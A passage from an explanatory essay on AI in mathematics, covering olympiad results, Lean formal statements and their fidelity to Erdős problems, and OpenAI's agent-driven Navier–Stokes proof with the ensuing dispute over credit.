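
The second and third lines describe the property. The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", and the guess comes after it. Lean has no statement to check until somebody fills in the guess. A solver could fill it in with a copy of the property. The theorem would then be that the pairs with the property are exactly the pairs with the property, and the kernel would accept a one-word proof that would earn no points in the exam. The people who run the competition decide what counts as an answer.

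With the right guess, the proof is short.

1. Let m = ab + 1. Neither a nor b shares a factor greater than 1 with m, since such a factor would also have to divide 1.
2. It follows, by a theorem of Euler's, that there is a number k for which aᵏ and bᵏ both leave remainder 1 when divided by m. The same is then true for every multiple of k.
3. Take n to be one less than a multiple of k. Multiplying aⁿ + b by a gives aⁿ⁺¹ + ab, which leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab. That is m itself, so the remainder is 0. Since a shares no factor with m, m must divide aⁿ + b. By the same reasoning it divides bⁿ + a.
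4. This happens for arbitrarily large n, so if the sequence settles on a value g, m divides g.
5. Now take n to be a large multiple of k. Then aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b, and m has to divide it, because m divides g. So ab + 1 is at most b + 1, which forces a = 1. Exchanging a and b gives b = 1.

For the pair (2, 3), m is 7 and k is 6, which explains why a multiple of 7 turned up at n = 5. The argument relies heavily on the number ab + 1, which does not appear in the question, so a solver has to invent it as well as guess the answer.

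AlphaProof got its candidate answers from another model. A reader in Wieser's forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025) quotes the passage of the *Nature* paper that describes this. The team had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that could also run programs, generate hundreds of candidates, and the right answer was among them for all four problems. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the candidates. A wrong candidate is often easy to rule out, since one counterexample is enough, but the right one may still be hard to prove. For Problem 5, a combinatorics problem and one of the four, the team had the correct answer but never got a proof.

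### Proofs graded by people and proofs checked by machine

A year later the highest-profile results did not involve Lean. An advanced version of Gemini called Deep Think wrote its solutions in ordinary prose, within the exam's time limit. The IMO's own coordinators graded them by the same criteria as the students' work and awarded 35 points, a gold-medal score, as Google DeepMind (2025) announced. OpenAI reported 35 points as well. It had not entered the competition, but ran its model under exam conditions with no internet or other tools, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Three former medallists graded the proofs. Both systems got full marks on the first five problems and nothing on the sixth, which only six of the 630 contestants solved completely, as Marcus notes in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*

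The organisers had approached OpenAI about a version of the competition that did not use natural language. OpenAI declined because it was prioritising work in natural language, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*. Other developers, including the start-up Harmonic and the Chinese company ByteDance, pursued formal proofs. Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover each combined Lean with a separate geometry program and ended up with proofs of five of the six problems.

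Readers of a prose proof rely on graders to notice any gap, and readers of a Lean proof rely on the formal statement to match the exam question. Myers published his own Lean versions of the 2025 problems so developers could work from the same text. He wrote that if several developers reported formal results without agreeing on shared statements, "they've earned criticism for evading comparability of their results".

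Even then, a formal proof may cover only part of what the problem asked. *Magenta* (2026), a system that moves between prose and Lean, added a last step for the 2026 olympiad. After Lean accepts a proof, an AI judge compares it with the original problem and the system's own prose solution. If the formal version leaves out an argument that the prose contains, the system counts the solution as incomplete. A former medallist also marked the results.

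For some time, writing Lean was harder for general models than doing the mathematics. *LEAP* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, given 128 attempts at each problem, produced a valid Lean proof for 20% of the easier olympiad-style problems and 3.3% of the harder ones. Its rates were the same when it had to translate a proof into Lean. The model could already solve these problems in prose, so the difficulty was in writing code that Lean would accept.

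Systems built for Lean do much better. In December 2025 the start-up Axiom Math ran its prover on the Putnam, a 12-problem competition for university students. An official gave the company each part of the exam once that part had begun, and Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports eight complete Lean proofs by the end of the exam. The other four followed in the next few days. The company's record of the run, *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, reports that one proof took 165 minutes and 1,333 lines of Lean, and contained 78 theorems, although the problem required only one result.

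### Perfect scores in 2026

By July 2026 the olympiad was no longer a hard test for the best models. GMA News reports in *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) each announced a perfect score of 42. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human help and that it sent its solutions to the organisers for grading. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42.

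The price has fallen as well. The software company Cline ran eight models on the six problems and had graders mark the proofs without knowing which model wrote them. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small model with downloadable weights, scored 30, one point above the gold threshold. Its run cost 12 cents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much, but still only about $17.

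Two years earlier, a slightly lower score had required specialised systems, hand translation and up to three days of computing per problem. The checkable goal stayed the same, but reaching it took far fewer resources because the provers had improved. Nobody in 2024 could have predicted either figure from the six problem statements.

### What the exam limited

In the terms used earlier, an olympiad paper has a bounded agenda and bounded goals, and the time limit bounds one of the means. The 2024 run shows that the time limit came from the exam rather than the mathematics. Lean would have accepted a correct proof after an hour or a year, and the team let AlphaProof continue after the exam's time ran out. The list of questions also grew in practice, because AlphaProof added its own variations of the committee's six problems to help solve the originals. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI finished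 within the students' time limit, but with prose solutions that no kernel could check.

A time limit also doesn't restrict the number of machines. Ten thousand chips running for four and a half hours do as much computing as one chip running for about five years. In 2025 the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped (Himalaya Times, 2025).

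The time limit also excludes preparation. Students may train for thousands of hours before the exam, and AlphaProof trained for weeks. For the 2025 competition, Google gave Gemini a selected collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems, according to a company statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. The AI systems' preparation is as legitimate as a student's, but it makes exam time a poor measure of the total work behind a solution.

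Newer tests keep this format but use harder problems. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, gave five AI systems ten problems from research mathematics and 24 hours to solve them without human input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for 36 dollars. ProofCouncil, a system that uses the same model more extensively, answered nine for 1,888 dollars. It got two more correct answers at about 50 times the cost. Minsky's imagined machine keeps adding computers because of the same pattern of shrinking but positive returns. In this test, the 24-hour limit and the entrants' budgets limited how much computing the systems could do.

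The solutions were in prose, so thirty experts spent two days grading them for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. They found adequate citations, which proof checkers do not assess, in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. First Proof's organisers also knew before the test that every problem had a solution of at most 12 pages. Someone working on an open problem does not know in advance that a short solution exists, and may not know whether the statement is true.

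## The Erdős problems: when the formal statement is not the question that was meant

Nobody had checked the open problems of Paul Erdős the way an olympiad committee checks its questions before an exam. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, published more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, many with a cash prize. When he died in 1996, his questions were scattered through papers and letters. In early 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, Erdős Problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom worked out the most sensible version himself where Erdős had written unclearly.

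The list of Erdős problems is still growing, although Erdős died in 1996. At the end of October 2025 it had 1,105 problems, of which 685 were open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). By August 2026 it had 1,217, of which 652 were open. The number of solved problems had risen by 145, but the number of open ones had fallen by only 33, because Bloom had added 112 problems.

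Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection that Google DeepMind released in May 2025, states open problems in Lean. Contributors write `sorry` where the proof should go, and any person or AI system may try to replace it. The collection's paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), counts 7,559 statements. Of these, 1,642 are open conjectures, including 827 from Erdős. There are fewer open problems on Bloom's site because one problem can have several parts and variants in the collection.

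The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, so people have to judge statement fidelity, meaning whether the Lean version matches the question mathematicians meant.

### Problems that were open because nobody had looked

On Bloom's site, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. Scientific American reports that in 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the problems into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published answer. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone to work for OpenAI, then used GPT-5 to search for more. It found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and partial progress on ten others. In October, people at OpenAI announced these as solutions to unsolved problems, although the model had only searched the literature.

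Amateurs made the same mistake in good faith. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved on its own before any human. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 olympiad selection test.

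### Gemini's answers to 700 open problems

The most systematic early study was *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by Google DeepMind. The team worked in stages through the 700 problems then listed as open.

1. Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, tried to solve each problem. It writes, checks and revises its proofs in ordinary prose.
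2. An AI checker threw out answers that it judged wrong, which left 212 candidates.
3. Human experts read the candidates. They set 12 aside as ambiguous and graded the other 200.

| Experts' verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Right as the problem was worded, but no answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Right, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

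The experts accepted the mathematics in 63 answers, but 50 of those answered a question other than the intended one. The paper's abstract describes five of the other 13 as apparently new and eight as already in the literature. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), the companion paper on Aletheia, counts only four open questions as resolved, which leaves nine with earlier solutions. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty.

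A prover that tries hundreds of problems at once can be expected to settle some statements that don't match the question that was meant. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test built on conjectures about integer sequences, warns that a faulty statement is often easier to settle than the sound one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are faulty, and that a prover settles half of the faulty ones but only 2% of the sound ones. It will settle 25 faulty statements and 19 sound ones, so more than half of its results will not answer the intended question, even though only 5% of the statements were faulty.

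Even a careful reading of an answer may not show whether a model rediscovered a published argument or remembered it. Problem 75 concerns graphs, which are collections of points with lines joining some of them. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that joined points always have different colours. Erdős asked for a graph whose chromatic number is a certain infinite size, ℵ₁, but whose finite parts are easy to colour. Aletheia gave a correct solution, and a second internal model solved a stronger version that Erdős had also asked about. Feng and colleagues tried to find out whether the second model had rediscovered or remembered its argument, but could not tell from its logs.

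That inquiry became pointless when outside experts explained that the listed problem omitted an intended condition, that the graph have only ℵ₁ points. Bloom's site had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper, where Erdős himself had made the mistake. He had stated the problem correctly in two other papers.

### Problem 124

In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician working with the start-up Harmonic, ran Harmonic's prover Aristotle on Problem 124. Aristotle produced a proof in Lean within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev as writing that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute".

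Erdős asked whether, given several bases, one can reach every large enough whole number by adding one number for each base, using only numbers whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1. Such a number is a sum of different powers of its base. For example, 10 is 101 in base 3, or 9 + 1. Erdős published the question in two forms. *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996) gives the harder form, and two problem collections from 1997 give the easier one. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now gives both forms in Lean.

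| | 1997 wording, which Aristotle proved | 1996 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Different whole numbers, each at least 3 | The same, and no number above 1 divides all of them |
| Size condition | The sum of 1/(d − 1) over all bases d is at least 1 | The same |
| Powers allowed for each base d | 1, d, d², d³ and so on | Only dᵏ and higher, where k is at least 1 |

The size condition holds for the bases 3, 4 and 7, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Under the 1997 wording, 1 counts separately as a power of each base, so the ordered list of powers begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. A short argument then settles the question for any bases that meet the condition.

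1. Add the powers to the stock one at a time, smallest first. Let S be the total of the powers in the stock so far, and suppose that sums of them give every whole number from 0 to S.
2. Let x be the next power. If x is at most S + 1, then adding x to the existing sums gives every number from x to S + x. No gap opens, and the stock now reaches every number up to S + x.
3. For a single base d, the powers below x add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵉ is the first power of d that is not below x. This is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
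4. Adding this up over all the bases shows that S is at least x − 1 times the sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1). That sum is at least 1, so S is at least x − 1, and x is at most S + 1. Step 2 therefore applies every time.

With 3, 4 and 7, the three 1s bring S, the running total of the powers, to 3. Adding the next power, 3, brings S to 6, adding 4 brings it to 10, and adding 7 brings it to 17. The next power is never larger than S. The argument covers every whole number, which is more than Erdős asked for.

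The other version is hard because it excludes the 1s. If k is 1, the smallest power is 3 while S is 0, so step 2 fails immediately. The condition on common factors also matters in that version. The bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 satisfy the size condition, but without the 1s every allowed power is a multiple of 3, and so is every sum. Including the 1s adds six units, which fill the gaps between those multiples.

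Steps 1 and 2 are a known result, Brown's criterion. The mathematician Terence Tao observed that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of that result, and that nobody had noticed until Alexeev ran Aristotle. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean version had a separate error, an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof happened not to use it.

Mathematicians resolved this within a day in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread that Anh Nguyễn opened on the Lean forum. Kevin Buzzard wrote that someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was right before anyone got excited. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and the problem very easy, about the level of a competition question. He had not tried the problem himself, "just writing it on the site and then moving on".

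Bloom also wondered whether Erdős had meant the harder version and miswritten it in 1997, but called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which suggests that its authors had missed it. Erdős is dead, so nobody can settle the point. Formal Conjectures keeps both statements as separate problems.

### How a formal statement goes wrong

Contributors to Formal Conjectures have found and fixed 291 unfaithful statements. In 252 of them, the English was sound and the translation into Lean introduced the mistake. In 23, the source left out something that specialists take for granted, and in 16 the source itself was wrong.

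A missing condition can make a hard question trivial. In Problem 728, Erdős asked for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where ! denotes the factorial. He wanted a and b each to be larger than some small fraction of n, and a + b to be larger than n + C log n for a given constant C. If a and b both equal n, the two products are identical, so the first divides the second, and a + b is 2n, which is larger than n + C log n once n is big enough. The repaired statement also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, where C′ can be any number greater than C, which rules out this solution for large n.

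Barreto and Price got a proof of the repaired version from GPT-5.2 Pro in early January 2026 and used Aristotle to check it in Lean. This time nobody could find an earlier solution. Tao described the problem as solved in its spirit, "as reconstructed by the Erdos problem website community".

Degenerate cases cause trouble because software applies definitions literally. One contributor needed to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x + 1. The two lines below show the first attempt and the corrected version.

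```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all". Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and those above the highest power present are 0. For example, x + 1 has coefficients 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfies the first line. Any claim about all polynomials with odd coefficients would then be true because there are none, and Lean would accept a proof of it. The second line applies only to coefficients up to the highest power.

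Quantifiers, the words "every" and "some", are easy to put in the wrong place. In Problem 944, Erdős asked whether there is a graph that needs at least four colours and has certain other properties. The first Lean version fixed the set of points beforehand, so a "yes" required a suitable graph on every set of points. A graph with a single point never needs more than one colour, so the answer to the Lean version had to be "no", whatever the answer to Erdős's question. The corrected version lets the solver choose the points along with the graph.

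The same ambiguity can go unnoticed in English. Problem 288 concerns pairs of intervals of whole numbers, and ends by remarking that the claim may also hold for "any k intervals". Rao (2025), in *Erdős Problem 288*, asked other contributors whether "any k" meant some k or every k. If it means some k, one easy case is enough to prove the claim. Another contributor replied that he was nervous about the case of a single interval.

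### Whether repair comes to an end

Formal Conjectures uses three main remedies. The first is review by people who know both Lean and the relevant branch of mathematics. Mathlib experts also audited the initial problems before the release, and AI models now help reviewers compare each Lean statement with its source.

Contributors also prove sanity checks, which are small facts that should hold if a definition is right. For the polynomial example, a useful check is that x + 1 has odd coefficients, which the first attempt would have failed. More than a third of the collection consists of such checks and other basic facts about its definitions.

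Automated provers regularly try to prove each open statement and also its negation. A quick success either way is suspicious for a question that is supposed to be hard, and when the maintainers inspect these successes, they mostly find faulty statements. People therefore respond to a success by checking the formal statement against its source. A failed proof search is mildly reassuring because it suggests the statement has no such obvious fault.

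These methods work best on faults that make a statement easy to prove, because a prover can't exploit a fault that leaves the statement as hard as before, or harder. The maintainers later audited a random sample of 100 statements of solved problems and basic facts, and found at least 14 unfaithful ones that the reviewers had missed. Seven differed slightly in meaning from the originals but were still valid problems and at least as difficult. Four were impossible to prove as stated, and three were weaker than the intended claim.

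Every repair also produces a new statement that someone has to judge. Problem 978 began as a short question about a polynomial f of degree k: are there infinitely many n for which f(n) is not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime? After several attempts to formalize it, the question had three added conditions: the degree must exceed 3, it must not be a power of two, and no prime's (k − 2)th power may divide every value of f. If one did, the answer would immediately be "no". Each condition is reasonable, but deciding that Erdős would have wanted it required someone who understood the purpose of the question.

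Sanity checks also depend on human judgment, because somebody must decide whether the check itself is correct, but that judgment is usually easier. For example, anyone can see that the coefficients of x + 1 are odd. Repeated checking can thus replace one difficult judgment with several simple ones, and for a well-understood question people may soon agree that the formal statement is right. No program can certify that they have reached that point. Tools that confirm that a proof matches a given formal statement apply only after people have settled on the statement.

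Sometimes a question has no single correct formal version, and the answer depends on the reading. One part of Problem 741 uses the word "density", the proportion of whole numbers that belong to a set. The proportion among the numbers up to N may settle on a value as N grows or keep fluctuating, so "density" can mean the value it settles on, the highest value it keeps returning to, or the lowest. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that combines AlphaProof with a Gemini model, disproved the claim for the first reading and proved it for the second. According to Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the third is still open.

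In practice, someone with authority ends the process by choosing an interpretation. When Bloom selected problems for *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test of AI models that he and Tom Adamczewski of the research institute Epoch AI published in 2026, he found several that could mean more than one thing. For each, he picked the interpretation that best fitted the problem's "spirit", usually the hardest one. This is a sensible rule for a test because it avoids rewarding trivial answers, but it relies on a judgment about what is worth asking, and another mathematician could have chosen differently.

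### How many Erdős problems AI has solved

A count of solved problems depends on the same judgments. The agent AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, according to the abstract of *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026). All nine proofs passed the kernel's check, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that they prove nine formal statements belonging to seven problems. They consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. The other three are Problem 741, which has three readings; a problem with one part still open; and a problem for which the agent settled only a variant.

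Tao started a public register of AI work on the problems. *Scientific American* reported that AI had helped get about 100 of them marked as solved since October 2025, mostly through literature searches. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted the register's entries up to 30 June 2026.

| Kind of contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI working alone | 57 |
| AI result alongside existing literature | 24 |
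| AI result building on existing literature | 37 |
| People and AI working together | 116 |

Adding these numbers would not give the number of solved problems, because a problem can appear in more than one row and the register records many kinds of activity, not only complete solutions. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted papers, many of them on Erdős problems, also declines to give a definitive count of open problems solved.

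The solutions changed more clearly in kind than in number. Bloom had long objected to using his list to measure AI progress, because many of the early successes were on forgotten problems that needed only small changes to known methods. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's Astra model solved three more Erdős problems in August. Adamczewski and Bloom name Problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183 as famous questions with a long record of papers and partial results.

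*FrontierMath Erdős* tested five models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five. One was Problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model proved that no such fraction exists. Two attempts found essentially the same disproof, one for $405 and the other for $1,384, and two more attempts failed. The whole series of attempts cost more than $220,000 and left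 the other 63 conjectures unsettled.

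## Navier–Stokes: ten thousand agents on one question

One successful attempt at Erdős's Problem 1 cost $405, whereas in September 2026 OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about moving fluids. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for the first correct solution to each. Until September 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven.

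### The question and its four versions

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous instead of tracking its molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇·u = 0.

- u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as the flow carries it along.
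- −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure.
- νΔu is the effect of viscosity, the friction between neighbouring parcels, which evens out differences in speed.
- f is any force from outside, such as stirring.
- ∇·u = 0 means that nobody can compress the fluid, so squeezing it in one direction stretches it in another.

The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth, with no jumps or kinks, must stay smooth forever, or whether it can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit within a finite time. At a singularity the equations would stop describing the fluid, since real water cannot move infinitely fast. The term (u·∇)u contains the velocity twice, so a fast flow can make itself faster, while viscosity counteracts this. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but not that they stay smooth.

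Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem gives four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Any smooth force | Some starting flow and force lead to a breakdown |
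| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Any smooth force | Some starting flow and force lead to a breakdown |

Statements A and C could both be true. A fluid left alone might always flow smoothly, even if a suitable force can make the flow break down. A proof of either statement would qualify for the prize.

### The flow that OpenAI constructed

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves statement C, and D follows from the same construction. Its main theorem is that, for every positive viscosity, some smooth force acting in a limited region for a limited time takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed by time 1, while the fluid's kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit.

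Because the force can be chosen, any incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite satisfies the first equation if f is defined as whatever is left over when the flow is substituted in. But this leftover usually becomes infinite as well, and the problem requires a smooth force. The proof therefore needs a flow in which the infinite terms cancel.

1. In the core of the flow, a vortex spirals inward and sends fluid out along its axis. Fluid that moves closer to the axis spins faster, as a skater does when pulling in their arms. The core satisfies the equations to a first approximation.
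2. Far from the axis, the fluid moves in circles and slows down with distance. This outer part needs no force at all.
3. Joining the two parts leaves a mismatch in the ring-shaped region between them. A force that made up for it would become infinite at time 1.
4. Small ripples in that region supply the missing push instead. An extremely weak force starts each ripple, and the ripple then grows by taking energy from the surrounding flow. Two families of ripples carry momentum around the axis and along it in the right proportions to cancel the infinite part of the mismatch.
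5. Further corrections remove the remaining infinite terms, and the force that is left stays smooth through time 1.

The energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks quickly enough. Let τ be the time remaining before the singularity, and let h be a positive number below 1/100 that the construction fixes. The table ignores constant factors and uses h = 0.005 as an example.

| Quantity in the core | Changes in proportion to | When τ is one millionth |
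|---|---|---|
| Radius | τ to the power 1/2 | 0.001 |
| Height | τ to the power 1/2 − h | 0.00107 |
| Speed | τ to the power −1/2 − h | 1,072 |
| Kinetic energy | τ to the power 1/2 − 3h | 0.0012 |

Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared. The squared speed is then over a million, but the volume is about a billionth, so the core's total energy falls towards zero as its speed grows.

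### Breakdown without a force

The proof matches Fefferman's official text, which explicitly allows a force, but many experts had pictured the problem without one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize, though only through a controversial loophole. Unlike with the faulty Erdős statements, nobody dropped a condition or mistranslated anything. The kernel could confirm that OpenAI had proved its theorem, but not that the theorem was the version that qualifies for the million-dollar prize.

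Soon afterwards, Lei and Ren (2026) showed in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* that the force can be as weak as one likes, provided that the fluid is already moving at the start. Their argument takes a moment just before the singularity as the new starting time and magnifies the flow from then on. If lengths become 10 times larger, times 100 times longer and speeds 10 times smaller, the equations keep their form and the force becomes 1,000 times weaker. Greater magnification weakens the force further, but never to zero.

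On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, released a proof that some smooth flows break down without any applied force, both in open space and in the repeating box. That would make statements A and B false. They produced the proof with heavy use of AI. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) explains that the pair first computed an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby.

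The Lean version of this second proof has about 600,000 lines, but it assumes that a specific numerical flow profile exists. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a separate calculation supports this assumption, but that the pair had not released the profile or the calculation as of 21 November. Lean therefore checked that the profile leads to the breakdown, but not that the profile exists. A and B stay unsettled until other mathematicians can check the profile.

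If the profile holds up, the remaining questions are outside the prize problem. Both proofs construct special flows, and neither shows how common breakdown is among ordinary ones. Mathematicians are also still working out how to explain the proofs, although the goal itself was complete once Lean had accepted the first one. Lei and Ren wrote a two-part exposition of OpenAI's argument and then simplified it. The original argument corrects the ripples in repeated cycles, each starting from the error that the last one left. Lei and Ren replaced most of this procedure with a single equation to solve at each range of scales.

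### Four days in September

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company got the proof. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September it began running the model on every open Millennium Prize Problem and a few other important questions. Many copies ran at once as agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The agents worked in groups and could message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove statements A and B, and others tried to prove C and D.

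OpenAI also gave the agents problems it considered easier. One was whether flows can break down under the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and found a flow that breaks down with no outside force. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* contains the proof.

That success led OpenAI's researchers to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler solution. They switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. They also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared the researchers to a "bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium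 Problems’* (2026).

A group of roughly 10,000 concurrent agents reached the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

OpenAI also published totals for messages and for output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes.

| | All problems | Navier–Stokes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
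| Messages between agents | 4.9 million | 2.7 million | 55% |
| Output tokens | 300 billion | 130 billion | 43% |

OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a post on his blog, Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, company representatives also said that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. The $15 million figures are prices, and OpenAI's own cost may have been quite different.

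Nobody could have predicted from the equations how many agent-hours each question would take. The Euler proof took at most about 5,000. Navier–Stokes took at most 880,000, the total if all 10,000 agents in the successful group ran for the full 88 hours. Even a tenth of that would be far more than the Euler question needed, although the two equations differ by only one term.

### A rumour and a dispute over credit

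OpenAI's researchers launched the effort after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They were also encouraged by the new model's results on other tests. The company later realised that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had proved that flows under the Euler equations can break down with a smooth outside force. The two had not solved a prize problem at that time.

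Tao called their theorem "a remarkable achievement". It completed an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The approach adds finer and finer ripples to a flow and uses the larger movements to amplify them. Earlier results of this kind needed rougher forces. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao 2026), written just before OpenAI's announcement, already describes breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations as something experts expected.

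A rumour that somebody has solved an open problem can be useful even when it is wrong, because it suggests that a solution is within reach. Olympiad contestants have a stronger form of this assurance, since they know that each problem can be solved. Willison compares the effect to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw is now enough for somebody to send agents to look for it. He suggests that news of an unpublished proof might likewise lead companies to spend millions of dollars to reach the result first.

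Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked on their project for almost a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), they published earlier than planned, and OpenAI announced its own result about 12 hours later. Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI concentrated on outside forces, an "often-ignored piece of the Clay problem", only after learning of the pair's work. He also says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts the pair had put into Codex, and got no answer.

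OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release, and says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. It acknowledges that the pair were first with the forced Euler result and says it offered them a joint announcement.

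The two sides also disagree about those talks. According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's statement, OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write the paper about its result, but without Alpöge, because Alpöge worked for a competitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and has apologised for one remark.

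Everyone accepts that the rumour came before OpenAI's effort and helped to start it. The evidence that OpenAI's agents copied Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof is weak. Statements C and D had been public since 2000, and the agents solved the unforced Euler problem, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet done. Neither fact shows whether the pair's drafts influenced the model's training. Only OpenAI's training records, which are not public, could settle that.

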